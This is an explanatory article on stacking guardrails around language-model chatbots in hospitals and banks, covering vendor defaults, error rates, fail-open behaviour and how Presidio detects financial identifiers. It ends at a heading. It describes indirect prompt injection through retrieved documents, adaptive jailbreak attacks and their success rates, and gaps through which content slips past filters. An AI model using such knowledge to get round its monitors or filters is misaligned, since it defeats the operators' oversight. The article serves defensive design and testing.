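# Layered guardrails for language-model applications: what default settings miss in medicine and finance, and how much stacking helps

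## What a guardrail stack is and how it is measured

A guardrail is a check outside a language model that inspects, blocks or rewrites the model's inputs or outputs. Organisations that build chatbots on language models, including hospitals and banks, usually put several guardrails around one model. Each guardrail is a layer, and the layers that handle the same request form a stack. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to act on the risks in them. This definition covers both a ten-line script that looks for card numbers and a second language model that reads every answer before the customer sees it.

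Developers often take these checks from ready-made libraries and cloud services. Each tool has default checks, categories and thresholds, which apply unless the developer changes them. The same defaults have to suit a shop, a school and a games company, so anyone working in a specialised field needs to know what they miss in text such as a discharge letter or a question about securities law. Anyone considering a further layer also needs to know how much protection it adds, especially when someone is trying to get past the existing layers.

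### The path of one request

Suppose a patient gives a hospital's chatbot her name and record number and asks whether she can take ibuprofen with the blood thinner the clinic prescribed.

Her message first reaches an input filter, which can pass it on, block it or rewrite it. The filter receives her words and sometimes the earlier conversation, but no documents or answer, because nothing has been retrieved or generated yet. In NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, a rejection at this stage stops all further processing, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, sells a hosted equivalent. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service tests the input against every configured policy at the same time, and if any test fails, the user gets a fixed message instead of an answer.

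A second check searches the message for personally identifiable information (PII), such as a name or an account number. In a hospital, it must also find protected health information (PHI), the term in US law for health data that someone could tie to a person. A PII detector can block the message, but masking the item is more useful. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes masking as replacing the item with a tag such as {NAME}. The model still receives the medical question. Blocking would be a poor choice here because patients can hardly ask about their own care without mentioning themselves.

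The application now fetches documents, such as a medicine leaflet, the clinic's guidance and perhaps part of the patient's record. A bank's chatbot would fetch the terms of an account. The input filter ran before this text arrived, so it does not protect against it. A document may contain another patient's details, or instructions that an outsider planted to redirect the model, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. A retrieval check reads each passage and can drop or edit it. Many stacks may lack this check, since NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists input and output checks as the most common kinds. If the chatbot can also take actions, such as booking an appointment or moving money, another check can examine its calls to outside tools and the results.

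The main model receives the developer's instructions, the masked question and the passages as one continuous text. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) point out in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* that no separate channel marks which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. The model can answer or refuse, and a refusal at this point comes from its own training, not from the guardrails.

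An output filter then checks the draft answer. Some filters also receive the question, which they need to judge an answer like "yes, twice a day is fine." The filter can pass the answer, mask part of it or block it. The check is harder to time when a chatbot displays its words as the model produces them. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a compromise in which every request and reply goes through a proxy called Guard. Guard holds a streamed reply back until the end of each sentence, checks that sentence and releases it. Harm that is visible only in the whole answer may therefore be detected after the user has read part of it.

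The last step is a moderation check, often through a moderation API, a hosted service that scores text against the provider's list of harm categories, called a risk taxonomy. The hospital's own software then acts on the scores. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that developers can call OpenAI's version before or after the main model runs. The check has no access to the leaflet or the patient's record. If the taxonomy covers violence and hate but not unsafe dosing, a fluent answer with the wrong dose gets low harm scores.

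The patient reads an answer, an answer with pieces missing, or a stock refusal. She usually cannot tell which step produced it.

The order of layers varies between real stacks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), production stacks usually run a low-compute pattern filter first, then a model-based classifier, then checks for business rules and output format. IBM's system, described in *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), runs all its detectors in parallel, so the user waits only as long as the slowest one takes. A policy manager then chooses the action. If any one layer can veto a request, as in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an attack succeeds only if every layer lets it through.

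That protection disappears if one check decides whether the others run at all. Bayoumi and colleagues first used a classifier as such a gate, to spare harmless requests the extra handling. It scored each prompt, and only those it flagged went through the next layer. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful test requests, which then reached the model without passing through any other defence. These requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, and the researchers removed the gate.

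### How a check reaches its verdict

Guardrails differ in method as well as position. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of guardrails against attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, sorts them into checks based on fixed rules, statistical models and large language models. The last group covers two different tools, since it includes both language models trained specifically for moderation and general ones only instructed to moderate.

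Fixed patterns are the method that needs the least computation. A regular expression, a formula for strings of characters, can describe the format of an email address or a sixteen-digit card number, and the check fires whenever text matches it. Anyone can read the rule and see why it fired. But the rule ignores meaning, and it misses record numbers in formats its author had never seen.

A small trained classifier learns from examples instead. Its developers collect texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and train it to give high scores to the harmful ones. The developer then picks a threshold, and the application blocks any text that scores above it. The classifier can catch wordings that no rule covers, but how well it does so depends on its training data. A classifier trained on social media posts, for example, has learned from few clinical notes.

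A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The best-known family is Meta's Llama Guard, which assigns the user's message and the reply to categories. A developer can rewrite the list of categories without retraining the model. Dong and colleagues caution that the result still depends on how well the model understands the categories, so adding one does not guarantee that the guard can apply it.

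The remaining method is to use a general language model as a judge. The developer writes a policy in ordinary prose, for instance that the chatbot must never recommend a change of dose, and asks the model whether a given text breaks it. A judge needs no labelled data and can explain its decisions, but it takes far more computing than a pattern or a small classifier. The main model can also serve as the judge. In the final design that Bayoumi and colleagues tested, the model rereads its own draft without the conversation that produced it. Such a check can catch only what the model recognises as harmful, so it may miss the same problems the model missed when writing the draft.

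Commercial products mix the methods. Red Hat's *Chapter 7. Configuring the Guardrails Orchestrator service* lists pattern detectors, small classifiers and guard models. Checks also differ in what they return. A classifier gives one label for a whole passage, while a PII detector has to return the exact words it found so that the application can mask them. IBM's system adds detectors that compare text with reference sources to find leaked documents or verify facts.

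### Why developers do not rely on the model's own training

Companies that build language models already train them to refuse harmful requests, but this training leaves gaps, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. The training relies mainly on people rating the model's answers, and raters make mistakes. Some answers are hard for anyone to rate. In one of the report's examples, even an experienced doctor needs time to judge a reply about whether to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, to a 75-year-old woman with kidney disease and a history of falls. Developers also train models against known attacks, but they need examples of a failure first, and attackers keep finding new methods. One crowd-sourced project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

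Hospitals and banks may use a domain-specific model, which has had further training on medical or financial text. *Beyond Training* cites earlier research showing that further training can disable a model's safeguards. A bank that rents a model also has reason to write its own filter, because it cannot retrain the model to follow the bank's compliance rules.

Outside checks also have weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that they require extra computing and remain open to some attacks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) adds that an external guard has no access to the main model's internal computation, where signs of an attack may appear before the model produces any text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden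 output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide what the policy forbids. For some policies, no such algorithm exists. The proof gives no error rates, so they have to be measured.

### Counting the errors

A check can mistakenly pass something harmful or block something harmless, so measuring it takes two rates. Recall is the share of harmful or sensitive items that the check catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

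Suppose the hospital's chatbot receives 10,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, and its input filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless requests | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| All requests | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The filter catches 45 of the 50 harmful requests, or 90%. It also blocks 2% of the 9,950 harmless ones, or 199 requests, which might include a parent asking how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. Both rates look good, but precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is only 45 out of 244, or about 18%. The cause is the low base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. With 199 harmless requests for every harmful one, even a small error rate among the harmless requests can produce more mistaken blocks than correct ones. Overall accuracy hides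 this problem. This filter is right 98% of the time, but a filter that blocked nothing would be right 99.5% of the time.

Test sets rarely have the same share of harmful requests as real traffic. If half of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the same filter would make 4,500 correct blocks and 100 wrong ones, a precision of 98%. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text-safety API on synthetic messages about fraud, bullying and similar harms, in a study that a software company commissioned as an independent assessment. On English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), the API had a recall of 92.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3%. Its precision was 95.7%, with nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. If one message in a hundred were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 18%. Tuzhykov's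 own figure for that case is 8.3%, a cautious lower bound that uses the unfavourable end of both margins of error.

A much lower false positive rate improves precision, as does running the check only where harm is more common. In a worked example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), one in every 1,000 interactions is an attack, and a defence that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.4%. The paper also suggests reserving such checks for high-value decisions. A bank might accept far more false alarms on large transfers than on balance enquiries.

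Many papers condense precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same hospital filter scores 0.31 on the real traffic and 0.94 on the balanced set. F1 also measures a filter at only one threshold, which may not be one the developer can use. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares its guard, Iris, with a DeepSeek model on harmful requests. Their F1 scores were 88.8% and 88.5%, but when false positive rates were limited to 5%, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%. These figures come from the paper that introduces Iris, but its explanation applies more generally. Models that reason before they answer tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves no good place to set a stricter threshold. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found the same weakness at a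 1% limit, where a small classifier had a recall of 44.8% and a reasoning guard only 10.1%. For a hospital or bank, recall at an acceptable, fixed false positive rate is more useful than F1.

Two further measures describe the whole application. A false refusal is a harmless request that gets no answer, whether a filter or the model stopped it. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden result. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only when it gets past the guardrail and the model then produces harmful content, and they report separately how many attacks pass the guardrail, because a low attack success rate may be mostly due to the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the guardrail's refusals from the model's and found that the guardrail's share ranged from none to nearly all, depending on how they ran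 the test.

### Fixed tests, penetration tests and adaptive attacks

All these rates depend on who chose the requests and when. A fixed test set is a list of harmful and harmless items that the tester writes down before the test begins. Anyone can run it again, so it suits comparisons between two products or two settings, and it can show where a check is weak. On Tuzhykov's set, the API caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of bystanders' reports of harm in progress, though he left out a setting that the vendor offers for such reports. That gap would matter to a bank that relies on customers to report fraud against elderly relatives.

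The results apply to the system as it was on the day of testing. AWS updates the models behind its guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing. Even with the version unchanged, 3.2% of Tuzhykov's cases did not get the same decision in all three runs.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses. The glossary entry *penetration testing* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes assessors who try to defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. Automated scanners now do some of this work for language models. DeLuca and colleagues contrast these scanners, which simulate attacks, usually before launch, with guardrails, which work like a firewall on live traffic. A penetration test can reveal a hole in the deployed application, including one between two components that each work well. It does not measure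 how often ordinary users will meet a failure, and testers may find nothing only because they ran out of time.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the particular defence. Penetration testers may use this method, but researchers also run it as a measured experiment with a set number of attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues tested the same defences with both fixed and adaptive attacks. Against a fixed list of 300 harmful requests, the attack success rate on one small open model was 34.0% with no defence and 9.7% with their layered one. When they used a second language model as the attacker, with up to ten attempts at each request, the rates rose to 74.3% without the defence and 45.0% with it. The layers still helped a good deal, though proportionally far less than in the fixed test. They also raised the rate of false refusals on harmless questions worded to look alarming from 9.6% to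 19.6%.

Most of the rise seems to come from repeated attempts. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the chatbot's replies still succeeded on 70 with no defence and on 41 against the layered defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for instructions hidden in outside content, where defences with low attack success on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. It also depends on the attacker's capability. The attacker that reached 45.0% was a small, freely available model running on a consumer graphics card, and a better-equipped one might well do better.

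## What common guardrail tools check before anyone configures them

Guardrail tools differ most in how much they check before anyone configures them. NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI and LLM Guard are toolkits that provide little or no protection until a developer writes rules. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Microsoft's Azure filter and Meta's Llama Guard come with a predefined list of harms. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails falls in between, since AWS runs the checks but only against the policies a customer has configured.

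The table gives each tool's starting state, with the date of the maker's documentation, because defaults change.

| Tool | Checks active at the start | Default threshold | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails library (October 2026) | None | Depends on the check | Listing the checks in a configuration file and supplying models for them |
| Guardrails AI (July 2026) | None | Depends on the check | Installing checks and choosing what each does on failure |
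| LLM Guard, Python library (November 2025) | None | 0.5 in the maker's example for prompt injection | Loading checks and acting on the results |
| Llama Guard 4 (March 2026) | 14 harm categories | None: the model answers "safe" or "unsafe" | Running the model and acting on its answer |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint (November 2026) | 13 harm categories | A yes-or-no flag for each category | Calling the service and acting on the flags |
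| Azure's default filter (December 2025) | Four harms in prompts and answers, attempts to break the model's rules in prompts, known published text and code in answers | Medium, for the four harms | Handling blocked requests |

### Toolkits that start almost empty

NVIDIA's NeMo platform comes with three ready-made configurations. According to NVIDIA's *Default Guardrail Configurations*, the one named "default" applies no safety checks and passes every request to the model unchanged, which suits early development or a baseline measurement.

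A developer who wants protection has to pick one of the other two configurations. "Content-safety" sends the user's message and the model's answer to a separate guard model, which sorts text into 23 categories, including violence, hate and personally identifiable information. The developer must deploy that guard model or connect to a hosted copy. "Self-check" needs no extra model. It uses the application's main model to check whether the user's message breaks a general policy on matters such as impersonation and explicit content, and blocks the message if it does. It doesn't check the model's answers, so a wrong dose would still reach the patient.

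The open-source NeMo Guardrails library runs only the checks that the developer lists in a file. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* sorts the possible checks by when they run: on the user's input, retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, calls to outside tools, or the output.

The company Guardrails AI publishes ready-made checks, called validators, for its toolkit of the same name. Developers install the ones they want and combine them into a guard for inputs or outputs. The introductory example uses only one validator, which tests whether text has the format of a US phone number, so a developer who copied the example and added nothing would have a working guard with no safety function.

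LLM Guard, from the security company Protect AI, runs checks called scanners. The developer loads each one and can set its threshold. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* sets the threshold to 0.5 in its example and notes that the company is still testing the small classifier the scanner uses. A scan returns a cleaned version of the text, a verdict and a risk score. The developer has to decide how the application uses them.

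### Tools that arrive with a list of harms

A tool with 13 or 14 categories looks complete, so its gaps are harder to notice than those of a toolkit that comes with no checks. A hospital or bank has to read the category definitions to see what they leave out.

OpenAI's guide lists harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence as categories, some with subtypes. The illicit-acts category might catch instructions for fraud, but none of the categories covers personal data, false medical claims or unsuitable investment advice. Each category gets a score between 0 and 1, and the overall flag is positive if any category is flagged. The guide does not give the score at which a category is flagged.

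The endpoint also doesn't block anything, so the main model generates its answer as usual. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject. A hospital that blocked every flagged answer could therefore suppress a careful reply to a patient in crisis.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still describes the September 2024 version of the model, evaluated on the datasets available at that time. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies built on particular scores may then need recalibration.

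Microsoft applies Azure's content filter to all Azure OpenAI models except Whisper, which transcribes speech. The filter's classifiers grade text as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, the filter blocks text graded medium or high and allows text graded low. A blocked prompt produces an error that names the category.

Under Microsoft's definitions, general medical discussion of these subjects counts as safe. Patients talking about themselves are harder to classify, because personal experiences appear in the definitions of both low-severity and medium-severity self-harm. The low definition also includes seeking professional help, and the medium definition includes wishes to harm oneself. A patient's message to a hospital's chatbot about suicidal thoughts may therefore be rated medium. The application would then receive an error, so its developer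 should prepare a reply for the patient in advance.

A stricter setting would make this worse. The low level for sexual content includes medical prescriptions and diagnosis, so a clinic that used a stricter setting could block ordinary questions about sexual health.

The default filter has gaps that matter in both medicine and finance. Its listed checks don't include one for personally identifiable information (PII), though Microsoft offers a separate check that examines the model's answers. The check for instructions planted in retrieved documents was off by default in February 2025, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. Developers who turn it on must also mark where each document begins and ends in the prompt. Microsoft trained and tested the four harm classifiers in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

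Llama Guard 4's default category for specialised advice is hard for hospitals and banks to use. As worded in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it forbids any specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so a correct answer about ibuprofen and blood thinners breaks the rule as much as a dangerous one. If a hospital deletes the category so that its chatbot can answer medical questions, no other category covers a wrong dose. The privacy category raises a similar problem because it forbids sensitive personal information about private individuals, and a patient may well ask for her own test results.

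A developer who rewrites these descriptions also has to assemble Llama Guard's prompt correctly. The prompt must contain the conversation up to the user's message, and should include the chatbot's reply only when Llama Guard is checking that reply.

Llama Guard gives a one-word verdict with no threshold to adjust, but a developer can still set one. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, which describes the previous version, explains that the probability of the first word the model produces can serve as a score for "unsafe". The developer can then choose a cut-off for that score.

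Anyone checking Azure's current settings will find several names for the same family of services. The product page for Azure AI Content Safety was headed *Foundry Safety* by August 2026. Microsoft's support forum uses "Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane" and lists Azure Content Moderator as the former name. The surrounding platform has been renamed from Azure AI Foundry to Microsoft Foundry.

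### Why the defaults are broad, and what the makers advise

The makers say little about why they chose these categories and thresholds, but the range of their customers explains much of the choice. Nearly all customers want to block violent and hateful content, but most have no use for a rule about drug doses or securities, which would sometimes interfere with their applications. The Llama Guard 4 model card published by NVIDIA describes the model as "a good baseline for generic use cases". It recommends more complex systems for customers highly sensitive to harms that take current factual knowledge to judge, such as defamation.

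The default thresholds probably reflect how rare harmful messages are. Most of the extra messages that a stricter setting blocks are harmless, and customers notice these errors at once, while they may never learn of a harmful message that passed. Azure's low severity level also includes mild violence in fiction and slurs quoted in research papers, which a school or university needs to allow.

Companies that build on Azure's service do not always keep its default threshold. MuleSoft's gateway, which sits between applications and outside services, rejects content at severity 2 (low) or above by default, on a scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6. This is one step stricter than Microsoft's own filter. A bank that reaches the service through such a gateway needs to check both defaults.

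All the makers tell customers to adapt the tools. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* calls its example self-check prompts only a starting point and asks for further evaluation before production use. Microsoft says that guardrails for agents, which are applications that can act through outside tools, should fit each agent's purpose and should not be "applied as a single default". For unexpected results, it suggests considering whether medical or educational content needs a custom policy. It also recommends testing a configuration before launch, attacking it to find weaknesses, and measuring again after every change.

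Some of Microsoft's advice could mislead developers. The company recommends starting with restrictive settings and relaxing them later, which it describes as starting with higher severity thresholds. But a "high" threshold catches only the most severe content, so it is the least restrictive. Microsoft's overview makes the same mistake, labeling "high" the most restrictive setting and "low" the least, although the descriptions beside them show the opposite. An older Microsoft table correctly calls the setting that filters low, medium and high content the strictest. Developers should choose a setting by what it flags rather than by its label.

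Customers can loosen the filter by building a custom guardrail and raising its thresholds, but only those with Microsoft's approval can turn off the four harm checks.

A filter may not be running at all, so it is worth testing. Klymok (2025), a developer on Microsoft's support forum, reported trying to trigger every category of an agent's filter and getting a normal answer each time. Microsoft suggests sending a test prompt that exceeds a threshold and looking for the error.

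### How checks are joined

Most of these tools let a single check block a request. OpenAI's overall flag works this way across categories, and so does Azure's filter. Databricks, a data company whose platform can place guardrails around a model, rejects a request if any blocking check is triggered. This rule is easy to understand, but the checks' mistakes add up. If four checks each wrongly stopped 2% of harmless requests, and never the same ones, together they would stop 8%.

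In Guardrails AI, each validator has its own setting for what happens when a check fails. It can raise an error for the application to handle, or correct the text if the validator has a method for doing so. It can also send the model an explanation and ask for another answer, up to a set number of tries, or record the failure and let the text through. Two applications with the same validators but different settings can therefore give users very different protection. The company recommends raising errors in complex applications, because the developer can then respond differently to different failures.

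LLM Guard's server version runs its scanners in the order listed in the configuration file, according to Protect AI's *API*. By default, it continues after one fails. Protect AI advises developers to stop at the first failure to avoid unnecessary scans, but then the log will not show what later scanners would have found.

Running checks in parallel saves time, but if one check masks a patient's name while another is reading the message, the result can depend on which finishes first. NVIDIA tells developers to run checks in sequence when one of them rewrites the text. Databricks instead runs its blocking checks in parallel and starts the check that rewrites text only if all of them pass.

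NVIDIA also has an experimental option that starts the main model at the same time as the input checks. If a check rejects the message, the software cancels or discards the answer. The output checks still examine every other answer. This option works only in an optional engine that supports a few checks for unsafe content, off-topic requests and attempts to break the model's rules. The engine doesn't support masking, so if a hospital adds it, the software switches to the standard engine and gives a warning, or raises an error if the developer has chosen that setting.

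In Microsoft Foundry, a developer can assign one guardrail to a model and another to an agent that uses it, but the two don't work as layers because the agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's. An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the model's. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks for violence in the user's messages and the final answers, but not in the agent's calls to tools or the results they return.

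### When a check fails or runs out of time

A check that depends on another service will sometimes break down or respond too slowly. The stack can then let the text through unchecked (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

According to Microsoft's documentation as of November 2025, if Azure's filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without it and the application receives the usual success code. The only sign is an error message in the part of the response that reports filter results. An application that never reads this part will show the unfiltered answer as if it had passed. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, from 2024, already advised developers to check for that message.

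When OpenAI's endpoint checks a message and an answer as part of a generation request, either check can return an error instead of scores, and the application's code determines what happens next. OpenAI's sample code stops on an error, so a developer who keeps that code has a check that fails closed, meaning it blocks unchecked text. Code that reads only the flags may let that text through.

By default, LLM Guard's server allows 10 seconds to scan a prompt and 30 seconds to scan an output. Where Protect AI describes these limits, it doesn't say what happens to the text after a timeout, so a developer would have to force one to find out.

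LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to many models and guardrails, documents one outside check, PromptGuard, that fails closed by default, meaning that requests are blocked when the check is unavailable. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* describes another check that can be set to fail closed for maximum security or to fail open, letting requests through unchecked, for high availability. During a ten-minute outage, a bank might let its chatbot stop answering and send customers to the phone line. The decision is harder for a hospital if patients rely on the chatbot at night. A fixed message with an emergency number may be better there than an unchecked answer or no answer.

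Even a check that works perfectly can come too late. If the application streams its answers, OpenAI's scores arrive only when the answer is complete. By default, Azure's filter checks each portion of the answer before releasing it. In 2024 Microsoft also offered approved customers a faster mode that shows text immediately and checks it afterwards. In that mode, a warning could arrive up to about 1,000 characters late.

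### One configuration, step by step

NVIDIA's documentation for the NeMo Guardrails library includes a complete example configuration file. Suppose the hospital copies it unchanged, and the patient from the previous section writes in with her name, record number and question about ibuprofen.

The file lists three input checks. The first uses a language model to judge whether the user's message breaks the written policy. The second checks for signs of an attempt to break the model's rules. NVIDIA's sample settings for the second check are two cut-offs, 89.79 and 1845.65, based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. A developer cannot tell from the numbers alone whether these cut-offs suit messages full of drug names.

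Masking runs third, after the first check has already sent the patient's name to a language model that the hospital may be renting from an outside company. For input, the file lists only names, email addresses and card numbers to mask, so the patient's record number stays in the message.

The application now retrieves the medicine leaflet and part of her record, and another check searches these passages for sensitive data. The file lists the types of data to look for in inputs and outputs but none for retrieved passages, so the hospital would have to add them before relying on this check.

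Two checks then examine the draft answer, one against a written policy and one for factual accuracy. The file also lists names and email addresses as data to find in outputs, but none of its output checks uses the list. If the retrieved record contained another patient's name and the model repeated it, no step would mask the name.

To adapt the file, the hospital would move masking to the front and add a masking check for outputs. It would also rewrite both policies to allow questions about doses and block unsafe answers. Separately, it would have to describe the record number's format before any detector could find it.

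## How PII detectors recognise financial identifiers, and which they miss

A PII detector finds only the kinds of identifier that its developers described in a rule or trained it to recognise from examples. A payment card number is easy to describe in a rule because it has a known length and a check digit for detecting typing errors. A bank's own customer number is harder, since it may be eight plain digits that could also be a date. Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source detector, is a useful example because anyone can read its rules.

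### From a pattern to a score

Presidio runs a set of recognizers, each usually looking for one kind of identifier. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot about bank account 954567876544, a number from Presidio's demo text on Hugging Face.

The recognizer for US bank accounts starts with a pattern that looks for 8 to 17 digits, according to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, and this number has 12. Whoever writes a pattern also gives it a starting score for how strongly a match suggests the identifier. This pattern's score should be low because many other kinds of numbers have 8 to 17 digits.

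Many recognizers then apply a checksum, a calculation that every genuine number of that kind satisfies, and Presidio drops any match that fails. The recognizer for US bank account numbers cannot use this check because those numbers have no common checksum.

Next, Presidio looks for context words near the match, such as "bank" or "account", and raises the score if it finds one. Presidio's *Changelog* (2026) records an error in this step, where the software found the context word "lic" inside "duplicate". Developers have been able to require whole-word matches since February 2026, but the default still accepts parts of words so that compounds like "creditcard" count.

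Finally, a match's score has to reach a threshold. The default in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* is 0, which keeps even the weakest match, while the example in Microsoft's *No code configuration* uses 0.4. A higher threshold can discard correct matches. In *How We Pushed PII Recall from 76% to 98%*, a software vendor's test, Sabnis (2026) ran Presidio with a threshold of 0.6, and it missed four phone numbers. Presidio had found two of them, but the threshold excluded them because they scored only 0.4.

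Names have no fixed pattern, so a trained model runs alongside these rules and identifies people and places from the surrounding words. Microsoft's detector loads this model even if a developer's configuration file doesn't list it, so the developer has to switch it off explicitly.

### What a checksum can and cannot establish

The Luhn test for card numbers doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. A number passes if the total is divisible by 10. For the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes.

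A US routing number, which identifies a bank, has nine digits. The payments company Tazapay sets out the rule, which multiplies the digits by 3, 7 and 1 in turn:

3(d1 + d4 + d7) + 7(d2 + d5 + d8) + (d3 + d6 + d9) must divide by 10

For the routing number 021000021, the checksum total is 3 × 0 + 7 × 4 + 2 = 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. But about one in ten random nine-digit strings also passes, because the total is equally likely to end in any digit. Suppose a bank's messages contain 1,000 nine-digit numbers, of which 50 are routing numbers. All 50 pass, but so do about 95 of the others, so only about a third of the matches are correct. Nine-digit numbers are also common, since US Social Security, taxpayer and passport numbers all have nine digits.

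Context words can remove many of these false matches. Microsoft's Purview, a separate product for preventing data leaks, assigns medium confidence to a routing number if a context word appears within 300 characters, and low confidence otherwise.

The checksum for an IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, is much stricter. Presidio's demonstration text contains the IBAN IL150120690000003111111. A validator moves the first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with a number, counting from A = 10 to Z = 35. I becomes 18 and L becomes 21, which gives 0120690000003111111182115. Dividing this by 97 must leave a remainder of 1, as it does here. Accidental matches are rare because only about one random string in 97 passes, and an IBAN must also start with a country code and have the right length for that country.

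Checksums were designed to catch typing errors, so changing any single digit of a valid card number, routing number or IBAN makes it fail the check. If a customer mistypes one digit of her card number, a detector that requires a valid checksum will leave the other fifteen digits in the message, and anyone who reads them can recover the real number by trying a few possibilities.

Invented numbers can fail checksums too. NVIDIA's *Supported Entity Types*, the list for a different detector, gives 123456789 as an example of a routing number, but its weighted total is 159, which is not a multiple of 10. A test that used this number would record a miss for any recognizer that applied the checksum. Sabnis had the same problem with three made-up card numbers, which Presidio rejected because they failed the Luhn test.

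### Which financial identifiers Presidio covers

The table combines Microsoft's list of supported identifiers, as of January 2026, with the changelog up to March 2026.

| Identifier | Status in Presidio | How Presidio checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card number | On by default | 12 to 19 digits, checksum |
| IBAN | On by default | Pattern, checksum, context |
| Bitcoin address | On by default | Pattern, checksum, context |
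| US bank account number | On by default | 8 to 17 digits, context |
| US Social Security and taxpayer numbers | On by default | Nine digits, context |
| US routing number | Recognizer exists, but Microsoft's list omits it | Nine digits, checksum |
| Australian tax file number | Off by default since July 2025 | Pattern, checksum, context |
| Indian tax number (PAN) | Off by default since July 2025 | Pattern, context |
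| SWIFT code, ISIN, CUSIP | Absent | None |
| A bank's internal customer number | Absent | None |

Presidio's maintainers turned off most country-specific recognizers for English text by default to avoid false positives. The change makes sense for a US business, but an Australian bank that relied on the defaults would have stopped detecting tax file numbers after an upgrade, without seeing an error.

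It is unclear whether Presidio detects routing numbers. Tessl, which publishes reference pages for software packages, describes a Presidio recognizer for them with checksum validation, but Microsoft's list doesn't mention one. A US bank should test its own installation with a known routing number.

The absent codes identify banks (SWIFT codes) and securities such as shares and bonds (ISINs and CUSIPs) rather than people, which may be why a detector of personal data leaves them out. But a message that lists several ISINs with amounts describes somebody's investments, and a bank may need to keep that private even after masking the name. Other products cover some of these codes. NVIDIA's list includes SWIFT codes and routing numbers, and OPSWAT's *Detection Policy* adds ISINs.

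ISINs and CUSIPs have check digits, so a developer could write good recognizers for them. SWIFT codes have no check digits, and the short form is just four characters for the bank, two letters for the country and two characters for the location. The word DIVIDEND, in capitals, therefore fits the format of a code for a German bank.

### Numbers with no checksum and no fixed shape

Internal customer numbers are even harder to detect. Suppose a bank gives its customers eight-digit numbers and one customer writes, "It's 48210937, can you look into it?" The number has no checksum to confirm or reject it. Its length fits the US bank account pattern, but so do the lengths of many order numbers, phone numbers and dates. The message also has no context word, since people answering a question seldom say what kind of number they are giving.

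The remaining option is to adjust the threshold. A low threshold masks the customer number but also masks transaction references that the model needs to answer the question, while a high one lets the customer number through. If the bank has bought competitors and kept their numbering, some customer numbers may contain letters or have a different length, so the pattern won't match them. Hospitals have the same problem with medical record numbers.

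AWS's own scanner for stored data relies on keywords. According to its documentation, the scanner looks for phrases such as "customer account number" near bank account numbers. This suits forms and database exports, which label their fields, better than chat.

Unlike the makers of a general tool, a bank knows which customer numbers exist, so it could compare every eight-digit number in a message with its own records and mask those that match. Presidio's recognizers accept a list of exact words to detect, according to Microsoft's *Customizing recognizer registry from file*, but a file of several million customer numbers would itself need protection. A lookup in the bank's existing database seems safer. It would still miss mistyped numbers, and if the bank had issued most of the possible eight-digit numbers, many unrelated numbers would match too.

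### Why Presidio scored so low on PIIBench

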